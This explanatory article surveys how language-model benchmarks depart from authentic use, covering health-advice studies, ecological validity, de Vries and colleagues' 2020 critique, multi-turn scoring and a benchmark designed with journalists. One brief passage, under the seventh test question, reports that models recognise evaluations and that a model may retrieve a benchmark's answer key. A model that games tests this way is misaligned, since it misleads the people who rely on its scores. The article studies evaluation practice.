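# Calls to test language models in authentic use: what they propose and how far they go

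## What it means to test a language model as people use it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people encounter one through a product such as ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Researchers and companies compare models mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens it to a standardized test. Companies advertise new models with their benchmark scores, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that rely on such scores.

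Since 2020, a growing number of researchers have objected that these tests have too little to do with how people use the models. They want tests based on authentic use, meaning what people do with a system for their own reasons and in their own words, when no study has asked them to.

### How a benchmark produces a score

MedQA is a widely used benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. A script sends the model one question at a time, often preceded by a few worked examples, and records a 1 if the answer matches the key and a 0 if it doesn't. Each question goes in a fresh call, so the model carries nothing over from one to the next. The score is the average of these marks, so a model with 180 right answers out of 200 scores 90%. This is offline evaluation, in which the questions are independent and the model is tested outside any product, with no memory of a user.

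The scoring rule is difficult to design. Drawing on their experience of maintaining a popular program for running benchmarks, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that the best tools for recognising two sentences as equivalent are language models. Testers deal with this by offering multiple-choice options, matching the reply against a reference answer, having another model grade it, or paying experts to do so. Some newer tests use more elaborate rules. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 simulated health conversations and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, grades the replies against 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote.

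Small changes in the testing procedure can greatly change a model's score. Biderman and colleagues ran several older models on a set of science questions with two common styles of prompt (the text a tester sends to the model). Switching from the first style to the second raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, the result shifts by several percentage points depending on whether testers average over all the questions or over the subjects. A score therefore describes a model's performance under one particular procedure, which usually doesn't involve a user.

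### One health question in three settings

Suppose the question is about a sudden, severe headache. The headache may be harmless, or it may be a sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency care.

A model tested without a user receives a complete medical question, written by someone with medical training who has included the symptoms that matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten such scenarios, including a haemorrhage, directly to three models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.

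The same researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK, gave them the scenarios, and asked them to decide what to do as though they had met the problem at home. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models and the medical facts were the same as before, but now a lay person chose what to type and had to interpret the reply. Two participants described the haemorrhage in very similar messages; one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

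Nobody in that study had the headache, though, and the researchers say that written scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of having life-threatening symptoms. A worried person at home also uses a different system. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says that health answers can draw on a user's other chats, stored memories, standing instructions and connected medical records. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore get different answers, an effect known as personalization.

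A user may not ask an obvious health question. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to the chatbot. Among early testers who had a dedicated space for such questions, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it, for example when somebody planning meals wanted the chatbot to take an allergy into account. A test that opens with a clearly labelled medical question misses such cases.

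Testing a model with recruited participants instead of on its own changes who writes the prompts and who acts on the answers. Moving from recruited participants to people using their own accounts also changes the motive, the stakes and the product. It is not obvious whether this second change should improve or worsen the results. People know their own headache better than one they have read about in a paragraph, but they may also be frightened or have their own theory about it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) raises the question of whether people have as much trouble supplying context about their own concerns as about simulated ones.

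### Construct validity and ecological validity

Psychologists have two terms for what can go wrong here. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the thing it claims to measure. A construct, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, is a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly in the way one measures a person's height. Mathematical reasoning is an example. The tester has to pick a stand-in. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, illustrate this with a benchmark called GSM8K, where the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. (Andrew Bean led both this review and the health study.)

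The stand-in can fail without anyone noticing. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays with collapsed lungs in its training data also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the tube.

Ecological validity is how well a test's findings carry over to situations that occur naturally. A test can measure what it is meant to measure and still lack ecological validity. MedQA is probably a reasonable measure of medical knowledge, since medical boards use such questions to examine doctors. Yet in several cases in the health study, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while people using that model on the matching scenario scored below 20%. The exam results did not carry over to people using the model on a scenario,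 which is itself less natural than people asking about their own symptoms.

Conversely, a test can draw on ordinary use but measure the wrong thing. A company might report the share of thumbs-up ratings on its own chatbot's health answers as "medical accuracy". Because the ratings come from ordinary use, they do show that users like the answers there. But approval is a poor measure of accuracy, since a patient who asks whether a certain herb will cure her may well prefer to hear that it will, even if it won't.

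Ecological validity is the less clearly defined of the two terms. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace it to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it to mean the correlation between a sensory cue and the object behind the cue. The present sense is closer to another of Brunswik's ideas, that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. They also recall Urie Bronfenbrenner's point that a laboratory is a good place to learn how children behave in a strange situation. They advise researchers to name the particular context they care about instead of asking for studies closer to the "real world".

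### Why no benchmark measures "general" ability

People have used many benchmarks to support claims about much more than knowledge of one exam syllabus. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no finite set of test items can measure a general ability such as understanding language. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that promises everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

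The argument is roughly that if a benchmark result is to stand for a general ability, the choice of data and metric should follow from an account of what that ability consists of. In practice it seldom does. GLUE's developers, whose benchmark was for a time the accepted measure of progress in language understanding, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward file formats. ImageNet, a picture collection that had the same role in computer vision, drew 45% of its images from the United States and 1% from China. A bigger collection would still depend on someone's choice of what to include.

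Averaging a model's scores across tasks hides whether it is accurate enough for each one. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or better.

A reply to this also comes from psychology. If scores on several mathematics benchmarks rise and fall together across many models, and do so less with scores on other kinds of test, then the mathematics benchmarks probably measure some shared underlying ability. *Quantifying construct validity* treats this pattern as the core of construct validity in its original form. On this view, one can infer something fairly broad without testing everything. That seems right, but mathematics benchmarks also share a format. They mostly consist of self-contained problems with known answers, which the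 model receives directly rather than through a user. Agreement among their scores is therefore no evidence that a model can apply the same ability when someone in a hurry sends it a vague message.

Raji and colleagues object to claims that benchmarks measure general ability. They still want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

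Four years later, *Measuring what Matters* quantified the problem. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' example of a complete task is writing a correct database query in answer to a question, so even these benchmarks need not involve a user.

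The percentages are rough, because agreement between reviewers who coded the same paper was only moderate and the review left out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference. Still, the gaps are wide enough that better coding would hardly close them. Bean and colleagues also show how a reasonable choice of test items can mislead. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how well it handles the larger numbers that turn up elsewhere.

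### Seven questions to ask of a test

Researchers often call a test with real users, in the product or setting they normally use, a field evaluation. They differ on how much control such a test allows, so it is more useful to break authentic use into its parts than to rely on the label. In 2020, Harm de Vries and colleagues listed five ways in which language benchmarks depart from real use. Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design*, name seven choices in designing an evaluation: its setting, the type of task, the source of the inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the type of metric and the method of scoring. They add that the list is not exhaustive, and it doesn't include, for example, whether the user had their own reason to ask.

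The seven questions below are a working list, compiled for this reference from published accounts of evaluation design such as that of Dow and colleagues. No standard prescribes them, and a test can fall short on several and still suit its purpose. In an example from Dow and colleagues, one laboratory session may be enough to find out whether a system produces stereotyped text, but finding out whether it reinforces unjust social hierarchies may take long field studies.

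1. Are these people who would use the system anyway? A research panel can mirror a country's population, as the one in the health study did, and still include people who would never have asked a chatbot about a headache.

2. Is the purpose their own? A scenario hands the participant a goal, and the fee is a reason to see it through. Other users can simply leave. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, studied 11,000 health conversations from public collections of chatbot logs and found that a conversation typically ended soon after the user expressed pleasure or distress.

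3. Are the words their own? In those logs the average message ran to 24 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and people often left out details that a doctor would want. About 23% of the messages asking about treatment were leading questions, of the form "will this drug work for my condition?" Two clinicians reviewed 75 such messages, and in 18 of them both judged the suggested treatment inappropriate. Exam questions do not usually push for a wrong answer in this way.

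4. Is it the deployed product, with its memory and tools? A call to the bare model leaves out the stored memories, past chats and connected records that may shape the answer a user sees.

5. How long does use last? *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients through diaries and interviews as they used language models while seeking care. The models mostly gave emotional support, but some patients came to find the formulaic replies insincere and trusted them less, and for a few the sheer breadth of information may have added to their anxiety. A loss of trust that builds up over repeated use leaves no trace in a single test question.

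6. Do the results have consequences? A participant in the health study received £2.25 whether or not the imaginary patient reached a hospital. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which adapts ideas from survey economics, puts a similar question about the model: does it behave differently when it takes the stakes to be real?

7. Do the people, or the model, know it is a test? Paruchuri and colleagues suspect that people hold back when they know their chats will end up in a public dataset. Models can also recognise a test, rightly or wrongly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes models that state, in their answers or their written reasoning, that they appear to be in an evaluation. It also considers a model that recognises a benchmark and retrieves the answer key, in which case the score partly measures skill at web research.

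## The 2020 case for ecologically valid language benchmarks

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) made an early, full case for tests grounded in real use in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. A language user interface is a system that lets someone do a concrete job, such as booking a flight or querying a database, in ordinary sentences. Chatbots meant for company or entertainment fell outside their scope. Siri and Google Assistant were well known in 2020, but they thought language interfaces still had only a limited role in daily life, and they questioned whether progress on existing benchmarks would lead to more useful interfaces. Careful studies in earlier decades had mostly produced tens to hundreds of utterances, too few to train a neural network, so researchers had turned to cheaper methods that produced more data but less natural wording.

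### The four-step procedure

De Vries and colleagues describe what they consider an ideal way to build and test such a system:

1. Find a group of people who need help with some task, and for whom a language interface would work better than the tools they have.
2. Record conversations in which the task is done with a simulated system. Nobody can record people using a system that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can train the system without recordings. The way out is the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the machine. The user types a request, and the "wizard" turns it into a database query or some other command and replies.
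3. Train a model to predict the wizard's commands from the conversation.
4. Let people from the same group use the trained model, and measure how satisfied they are compared with users of a traditional interface or a rival model.

Most benchmarks of the time departed from this procedure, often in several ways. The paper lists five deviations: synthetic language, artificial tasks, participants who are not prospective users, scripts and priming, and single-turn interfaces.

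### Synthetic language, games, scripts and single questions

Synthetic language comes from a program instead of a person. In a restaurant dialogue from the bAbI dataset, the user asks for a table for eight in Rome with British food, then changes the party size, the city, the cuisine and the price range, one message at a time. After each change, the system replies "sure is there anything else to update". Templates like these also produce few pronouns that refer back to earlier messages, although such pronouns are common in human conversation.

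GuessWhat, which de Vries had helped create, is an artificial task in which a player asks yes-or-no questions to find a hidden object in a picture. The language comes from people and is varied, but hardly anyone needs a computer's help with this outside the game. The paper still allows artificial tasks for trying out new ideas, and it exempts popular games such as Minecraft, where a language interface might have real users.

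The main example of scripts and priming is *MultiWOZ* (2018), for which Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues collected 10,438 conversations between a "tourist" and a "clerk" in Cambridge. They had 1,249 crowd workers (people doing small paid jobs online) play the parts. A program randomly sampled each tourist's goal and turned it into written instructions. *Where is the context?* (2020) describes the workers as being asked "to want to achieve a certain goal". Several workers could contribute to a single dialogue, each reading the history before adding to it.

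Workers repeated the wording of their instructions in the conversations. One worker, instructed that "the restaurant should serve chinese food and should be in the south", asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues remark that just "Chinese restaurant" would be a more natural request. The instructions also limited what could happen. If no hotel had a room for three nights, they suggested trying two, so a search never took more than two attempts. Tourists finished one booking before starting the next, and nobody changed their mind about a restaurant after seeing the train times. A model trained on such conversations may have trouble with a customer who changes their mind.

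Some benchmarks avoided all of these problems by taking questions from search-engine logs. These came from real people who wanted to know the answer, but each person could ask only one question, so the benchmarks had no follow-up questions. In a simulated sales conversation from 1983, a customer asked for the largest disk of a certain type under $40,000, then asked "The largest under $50 000?", which makes little sense on its own. In a later study of people querying a database, 36% of the questions depended on context in this way.

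### What blind people asked

The evidence is most detailed for the remaining deviation, collecting data from people who are not prospective users. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about pictures. The best-known dataset, also called VQA, had more than 750,000 questions, and its creators mentioned helping visually impaired people as a motive. But the questions came from sighted crowd workers who were looking at the pictures. They were told about a smart robot that understood images and that their task was to "stump this smart robot."

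Blind people had meanwhile been asking their own visual questions through VizWiz, a phone app released in 2011 that let them take a photo and record a spoken question about it. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) made a benchmark from about 31,000 of these questions in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*.

The most common question was "What is this?" Other people asked what type of pills they were holding or what temperature the oven was set to. Some opened with "Hi" or "Okay", and a recording that started late could leave a fragment such as "oven set to thanks?" According to de Vries and colleagues, 21% of the questions required reading text in the picture. The photos were often blurred or badly framed because the photographers couldn't check them, and sighted people couldn't answer 28.6% of the questions from the image. Creators of earlier datasets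 had generally assumed that every question could be answered from its picture.

Gurari and colleagues used the blind users' questions to test three leading models trained on questions from sighted workers. Accuracy was about 0.14, against 0.75 for people. Further training on VizWiz data raised it to about 0.47, but most of that gain came from learning to recognise unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from about 0.07 to 0.78. On open-ended questions, the largest category, accuracy rose only from about 0.15 to 0.29.

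The models originally failed partly because they could only choose from the 3,000 most frequent answers in their training data, and that list included only 824 of the 3,000 most frequent VizWiz answers. This mismatch also comes from collecting data from the wrong people, because sighted workers trying to stump a robot have little reason to ask about banknotes or soup tins.

VizWiz comes close to authentic use, but the app's answers came largely from people, including crowd workers and contacts on social media, so users may have phrased their questions for a human. The researchers also removed more than 7,000 questions, mainly to protect privacy. The removals included pictures of prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail, which are probably among the things blind people most need someone to read.

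### Why a perfect history hides mistakes

Benchmarks with longer conversations also have a scoring problem. Testers usually score one reply at a time. To test the fifth reply, they give the model a transcript of the first four turns, in which the human wizard did everything right, and compare the model's reply with the wizard's.

Suppose a model books a hotel for Thursday when the customer said Tuesday. It loses a mark, but the next test item starts from a transcript in which the hotel is booked for Tuesday. A real customer would have objected, and the system would have had to understand the complaint, cancel and rebook. No test item covers this, and the training data contains no such exchange because the wizard never made that mistake. Two systems with equal marks could therefore differ greatly in how often the customer ends up with the right room. De Vries and colleagues conclude that recovery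 from mistakes can only be measured by having a person take part in the conversation and judging the conversation as a whole.

Results from the same year support the general worry. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) assembled 16 systems for MultiWOZ and tested them in whole conversations with a simulated user. TRADE, a component that tracks what the user wants, did better than SUMBT, another such component, when scored turn by turn (48.6% against 46.7%). But the system with TRADE succeeded in 22.4% of whole conversations, compared with 27.8% for an otherwise identical system with SUMBT.

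Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MultiVerse*, report that supplying models with a perfect conversation history was still widespread in 2025, and they made it the default in their own benchmark of conversations about images. When models instead continued from their own earlier replies, scores fell by up to 44.64%. Part of this drop reflects the loss of help rather than a failure to recover from earlier mistakes, because the supplied history consists of good answers by GPT-4o, which weaker models can imitate but would not have in use.

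Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied recovery more directly by simulating conversations in which the user's request was incomplete at first. The 15 models they tested scored 39% lower on average than when they received full instructions at once, and models that took a wrong turn early did not recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis, attributing the drop to miscommunication between user and model rather than a lack of capability. Their method considerably reduces the drop. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) still treats recovery as a problem to solve, noting that models can often correct an error once it has been located. Under either explanation, testing models only on error-free conversation histories would not have revealed the problem.

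### Three recommendations

De Vries and colleagues first urge researchers to design tasks with real users. Researchers could build on platforms people already use, or create something that would attract an audience, such as a system for querying government statistics.

Their second recommendation is to make evaluation data ecologically valid before training data. Natural conversations with the right people are expensive, and a test needs far fewer of them than training does. Researchers could keep training models on artificial data and use a small, realistic test to check whether the results carry over. This is the most practical of the three recommendations because a university laboratory could afford it.

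The last recommendation is that researchers not start incremental projects on benchmarks with low ecological validity. Nobody knows whether a small gain on MultiWOZ would help anyone book a hotel, so researchers would do better to work on ideas general enough to remain useful after the dataset falls out of use.

De Vries later took up the suggestion about government statistics in *The StatCan Dialogue Dataset* (Lu, Reddy and de Vries, 2023), for which the researchers obtained more than 25,000 live chats between Statistics Canada staff and visitors to the agency's website. The visitors had come for their own reasons and used their own words. In one test, a model receives the conversation up to the point where the staff member sent a data table, and must find that table. The researchers kept the most recent six months of chats for the final test, and models did markedly worse on these than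 on earlier ones. But staff wrote all the earlier replies in the conversations the model continues, so it never has to deal with its own mistakes.

### How far the procedure goes

The 2020 procedure is less strict than its name suggests. People adjust their language to the listener, so participants in a Wizard of Oz study should believe that they are talking to a machine. De Vries and colleagues doubted that participants would believe this in 2020, because a human wizard takes so long to respond. They therefore did not count awareness of the simulation as a deviation, "even though strictly speaking it is one".

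The larger gap is that the procedure does not require participants to need the answers, though the paper criticises existing datasets for this same fault. It only requires the right kind of people to perform the task. A business analyst who spends an afternoon querying a database for a study is a prospective user, but she may not care what the sales figures were. Of the seven questions to ask of a test, the procedure deals well with who the users are and whether the words are their own. It does not cover long-term use or results that matter to the participant.

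Satisfaction, the procedure's final measure, suits restaurant bookings because a customer soon finds out whether there is a table. For medical advice, it has the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings.

### What changed once chatbots had mass audiences

The chicken-and-egg problem behind the Wizard of Oz method has largely disappeared. People now use working systems every day, so nobody has to play the machine, and prospective users are easier to find. Access to records of real conversations has improved less. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies rarely release their conversations, for commercial and privacy reasons. Some public collections now exist, though, and researchers have built benchmarks from them.

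These deviations have persisted. Bean and colleagues found that 40.7% of the benchmarks in their review used constructed tasks and 31.2% included items generated by language models. The review stopped at 2024, but newer benchmarks look similar. Language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations from situations that physicians had listed, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, rejected any question that leading models could answer, which resembles the instruction to stump the robot. They present their benchmark as a test of closed-ended academic questions, so this is a fault only if someone reads the score as a measure of everyday usefulness.

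In *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) found most of the problems on the 2020 list in eight benchmarks where people ask about their own health data, such as sleep or blood glucose records. Only two of the benchmarks had developers who consulted end users directly. Templates produced questions like "How many days have I slept for 519 minutes or less today?" All the benchmarks that other researchers could reuse were single-turn. One labelled questions that needed clarification as "unanswerable", although people often ask vague questions and expect the system to follow up.

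Scripts survive in τ-bench, a test of customer-service systems in which a language model plays the customer according to written instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced this simulated user with 451 people. They found that the simulated customers had been too cooperative, giving complete information early and seldom pushing back on errors, which inflated the systems' success rates. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made systems look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The 451 people in the first study were crowd workers rather than real customers, and they too acted out written instructions, such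 as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, much as the MultiWOZ workers had done in 2018.

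## Ranking tests by realism and cost, and a benchmark designed with journalists

Replacing a simulated customer with 451 people takes time and money, and few developers could do it for every model and product. They need a way to decide how much realism they can give up in a test. Liao and Xiao propose one in their position paper *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023, revised January 2025), which sorts testing methods by realism and weighs that against their cost.

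Liao and Xiao start from the fact that companies now build a wide range of applications on a few general-purpose models. Someone, perhaps a product manager or a designer, has to choose the model for each application, and they think research on testing has neglected this person. They ask who should care about an evaluation's results and what those people are supposed to do with them.

### The socio-technical gap

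The term "socio-technical gap" goes back to Mark Ackerman's 2000 writing on software that helps people work together. He argued that there will always be a gap between what people need from a technology in a particular setting and what it can do, because people's behavior is flexible and depends on the situation, while programs require fixed rules and categories. He therefore wanted researchers to study the gap and soften its effects with "first-order approximations", workable solutions that meet part of a need and come with a statement of what they leave out.

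Liao and Xiao apply this to testing. No test can capture everything people need from a model, so they want testers to treat each test as an approximation with known limits. That requires research to find out what people need in particular uses of a model, and research to build tests that approximate how well the model meets those needs.

They turn to social science to describe how far a stand-in is from the real thing. Joseph McGrath defined realism as the relation between the situation in which researchers gather evidence and the situations they want it to apply to. Field studies in a workplace or community have the most realism. Controlled experiments tend to have less because the researchers intrude, and even a well-designed survey loses some by asking for answers out of context. McGrath also warned that increasing realism can make measurements less precise and findings less likely to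 hold in other places.

Mark Schmuckler (2001) split ecological validity into three dimensions: context, stimuli and human response. A test of how well a model summarises messages has a context problem if raters judge strangers' conversations that they will never have to answer. It has a stimuli problem if the conversations are ten tidy lines long when people's own threads run to hundreds of messages. It has a response problem if it measures grammar when readers want to know what to write back.

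### A map with two axes

The map grew out of research on explainable AI, which develops ways to explain a model's output to people. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim ranked methods for testing such explanations. In the most expensive, people use the explanations to do real tasks. In a cheaper one, they do something simpler, such as rating an explanation's quality, and the cheapest replaces people with a formula. Liao and Xiao noticed that this ranking involves two substitutions, one of the task and one of the measure, and gave each its own axis.

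Context realism is how closely a test reproduces the situation in which people will use the system. Human requirement realism is how closely the test's measure reflects what those people need. The map has no axis for Schmuckler's stimuli, so a tester using it still has to check separately whether the test items resemble what people would bring to the system.

Liao and Xiao's discussion puts the main methods in roughly these positions:

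| Method | Context realism | Human requirement realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain benchmark | Low | Low |
| Contextualised benchmark | Potentially higher | Potentially higher |
| Human ratings on general criteria | Low | Higher than a plain benchmark |
| Human ratings with a described situation | Higher than general ratings | Higher than a plain benchmark |
| Simulated users | Middling, but varies widely | Middling, but varies widely |
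| Controlled study with users | High | High |
| Field study | Highest | High, possibly the highest |

Their running example is a feature that summarises someone's past emails and chats to help them write the next message. They assume that user research has identified three requirements. The summary should cover the important points, be easy to understand, and help the person decide what to write ("actionability").

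A plain benchmark would compare the model's summaries with reference summaries. In one well-known dataset, the reference is the preview sentence that a journalist wrote for a news article. In another, annotators summarised conversations, following general instructions to be short and pick out important information. A high score means the model's summaries resemble these references, but it is weak evidence that someone back from holiday could use one to answer her colleagues. A single accuracy score also can't separate the three requirements.

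HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), the example of a contextualised benchmark, labels each test by task, subject area and language. It labels the news dataset as a test of summarising news in English, so a developer of an email product can see that it doesn't quite fit. Besides accuracy, HELM has six other measures, including robustness and bias, and it adds more for some tasks, such as factual consistency for summaries. Liao and Xiao commend the effort but object that its categories come from tasks that language researchers already studied. They want its measures to come from people's actual needs, and they doubt that practitioners benefit from seeing every measure for every use. One could add that labelling a news test makes it easier to interpret but doesn't make it any more like email.

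Human raters can judge several qualities at once. The usual criteria for a summary are fluency, coherence and consistency with the original text. These criteria help with the second requirement, but raters can hardly judge actionability without knowing who will read the summary and why. Liao and Xiao suggest giving raters a short story about the situation, a technique from surveys in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). For example, a rater might read that a colleague has been away for a week and must now tell her team whether she can take on a project.

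With simulated users, a program would read the summary and write the next message. Liao and Xiao place this method in the middle of the map, as a possible compromise between realism and cost, though they note that some simulations are much more realistic than others. They ask developers to base the simulation on studies of real users, check it against real users' data, and state where it is suitable and what it omits. Without such a check, simulated users can be too cooperative, like the customers in τ-bench. An expert who knows the users well could also play their part, which may be a good way to find a model's faults.

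In a controlled study, users would try the summaries on their own tasks. Researchers could measure whether the users' replies were well received, watch how people used the summaries, and ask whether the summaries were easy to follow. A field study would do the same in everyday life. It costs more, but it can uncover requirements that nobody had thought to list. For instance, people might care whether the summary of a quarrel makes them reply too coldly.

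Controlled studies rank high on the context axis only when participants work on their own tasks. The health study with 1,298 participants was also a controlled experiment, but its participants' illnesses were imaginary, so it belongs lower on that axis. Liao and Xiao call the map coarse and say that no category is always better than another.

### When a cheap test is good enough

Liao and Xiao want researchers to develop tests "from the downstream up", beginning with the methods closest to real use. For message summaries, a field study would come first and identify the qualities that help people write good replies. Researchers would turn those qualities into instructions for raters, then check the ratings against the field data. An automatic score would come last because it needs the most simplification. If one model's summaries lead to fewer misunderstandings but another model gets a better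 automatic score, the score is probably measuring something else.

This resembles the 2020 advice to save scarce natural conversations for testing rather than use them for training. Both approaches use a little realistic data to check results obtained with a lot of data that is easier to collect. But the check can become outdated if people change how they use a product, or if a new model makes mistakes that didn't occur when researchers validated the score.

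Researchers in human-computer interaction accept cheap tests early in development, to weed out poor designs, and for papers that make modest claims. Liao and Xiao would accept them from an academic introducing a new algorithm, but they consider it irresponsible for an organisation to make a model widely available after running only cheap tests. They give less guidance on the cases in between. For example, they don't specify how much testing is enough for a small company that adapts someone else's model for its own staff. They also leave open how to count costs, which include computing and people's time.

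Other researchers would prefer to measure general abilities such as reasoning, much as IQ tests do for people. Raji and colleagues had objected that no finite benchmark can measure a general ability. Liao and Xiao object that a score for reasoning leaves out how a model operates in a particular setting and how it affects the people there, which would be true even if a benchmark could measure reasoning. They add that standardised tests for people rest on evidence that they predict success later in life, and that critics still fault those tests for failing people with unusual histories.

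Defenders of general benchmarks could also use the comparison with standardised tests. If a reasoning benchmark reliably predicted which models did best in field studies, it would pass Liao and Xiao's own check. But some evidence suggests such predictions can fail even between closely related tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it emphasised the model's improved visual reasoning. The Columbia Journalism Review, in *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), reports that GPT-5 was slightly better than before at working out when, where and by whom a photo was taken. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, found it significantly worse than an earlier OpenAI model at working out the location alone. These were small newsroom tests of one model, but a newsroom that relied on OpenAI's claim about visual reasoning could have switched to a worse tool for locating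 photos.

### What scores are worth to the people who choose models

In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked practitioners a question similar to Liao and Xiao's opening one. They interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy, including engineers, professors, a nurse and a venture capitalist. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it adopted, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project.

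Academics could treat a higher benchmark score as success in itself, but people working on products and policy seldom found scores enough for an important decision. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. Another imagined a legal benchmark where all models score between 70% and 80%. A law firm can't tell from these scores whether to start using a model or wait for one that scores 95%. If human lawyers score 60%, the models are already doing very well.

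Many of the interviewees were therefore building their own tests around the uses they cared about. Some kept the questions secret so they wouldn't end up in a model's training data. The interviewees also agreed that benchmarks can't replace evaluation by people, but in practice developers mostly tried out their models themselves, partly because paying others is expensive. The study had 19 interviewees, nearly all of them men, and few had rejected benchmarks, so it is better evidence of why practitioners distrust scores than of how many do.

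### How the journalists' workshop worked

A newsroom choosing a model is in this position. In *Towards Ecologically Valid LLM Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) tried to design a benchmark around what journalists need. The Northwestern University researchers helped run a one-day workshop with 23 participants, held in May 2025 according to Hacks/Hackers' *Benchmarking AI Tools for Newsrooms*. All had some experience of using or developing AI for news. Most worked for American news organisations, and a few taught journalism at universities.

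The workshop covered six uses of AI:

- extracting information from documents
- searching by meaning rather than by exact words
- summarising
- turning a story into another format, such as a quiz
- background research
- fact-checking

It also covered six values: accuracy, transparency, uncertainty, accountability, objectivity and timeliness. The Columbia Journalism Review says the participants identified the uses, but the researchers had chosen both the uses and the values beforehand, based on earlier studies and a survey of the participants.

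Each participant then attended two 90-minute sessions in groups of three or four, one on a single use and one on a single value. In the sessions on uses, participants first wrote down how they used AI for the task. Next, they described a good result and who gets to judge it, sketched a test case, and considered where the data might come from. In the sessions on values, they also had to imagine how an AI system could violate the value. A researcher in each group led the discussion and took notes, which the team later sorted into themes.

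When asked what makes a good result, the journalists often named values such as accuracy, but what they meant by these values depended on the task. A summary for a reporter's own research has to meet different criteria from one that readers will see. A summary of a factual report should represent the facts accurately, while a summary of a narrative piece needs to keep some tension. In the session on accuracy, someone asked how you would know that the people checking the model were accurate themselves.

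The participants had rated efficiency lower than other values in the survey, so it didn't get a session. It still came up when they discussed particular tasks, as time saved or as the time needed to make a model's text fit to publish. Asking people to rank their values evidently produces a different list of requirements than asking them about a piece of work, and watching them do the work might produce a third.

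### A cookbook instead of a leaderboard

Participants also disagreed about what to build. Some wanted one standard benchmark for journalism, which could help newsrooms decide whether to adopt a new model. Many preferred what they called a "cookbook", a set of instructions that each newsroom could adapt. Li and colleagues chose the cookbook, hoping that newsrooms' versions might eventually add up to a benchmark for the whole field.

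They built three examples of information extraction. Each is a computational notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code the reader can run. The examples use PDF files, plain text and images from investigations by MuckRock, The Markup and The Washington Post.

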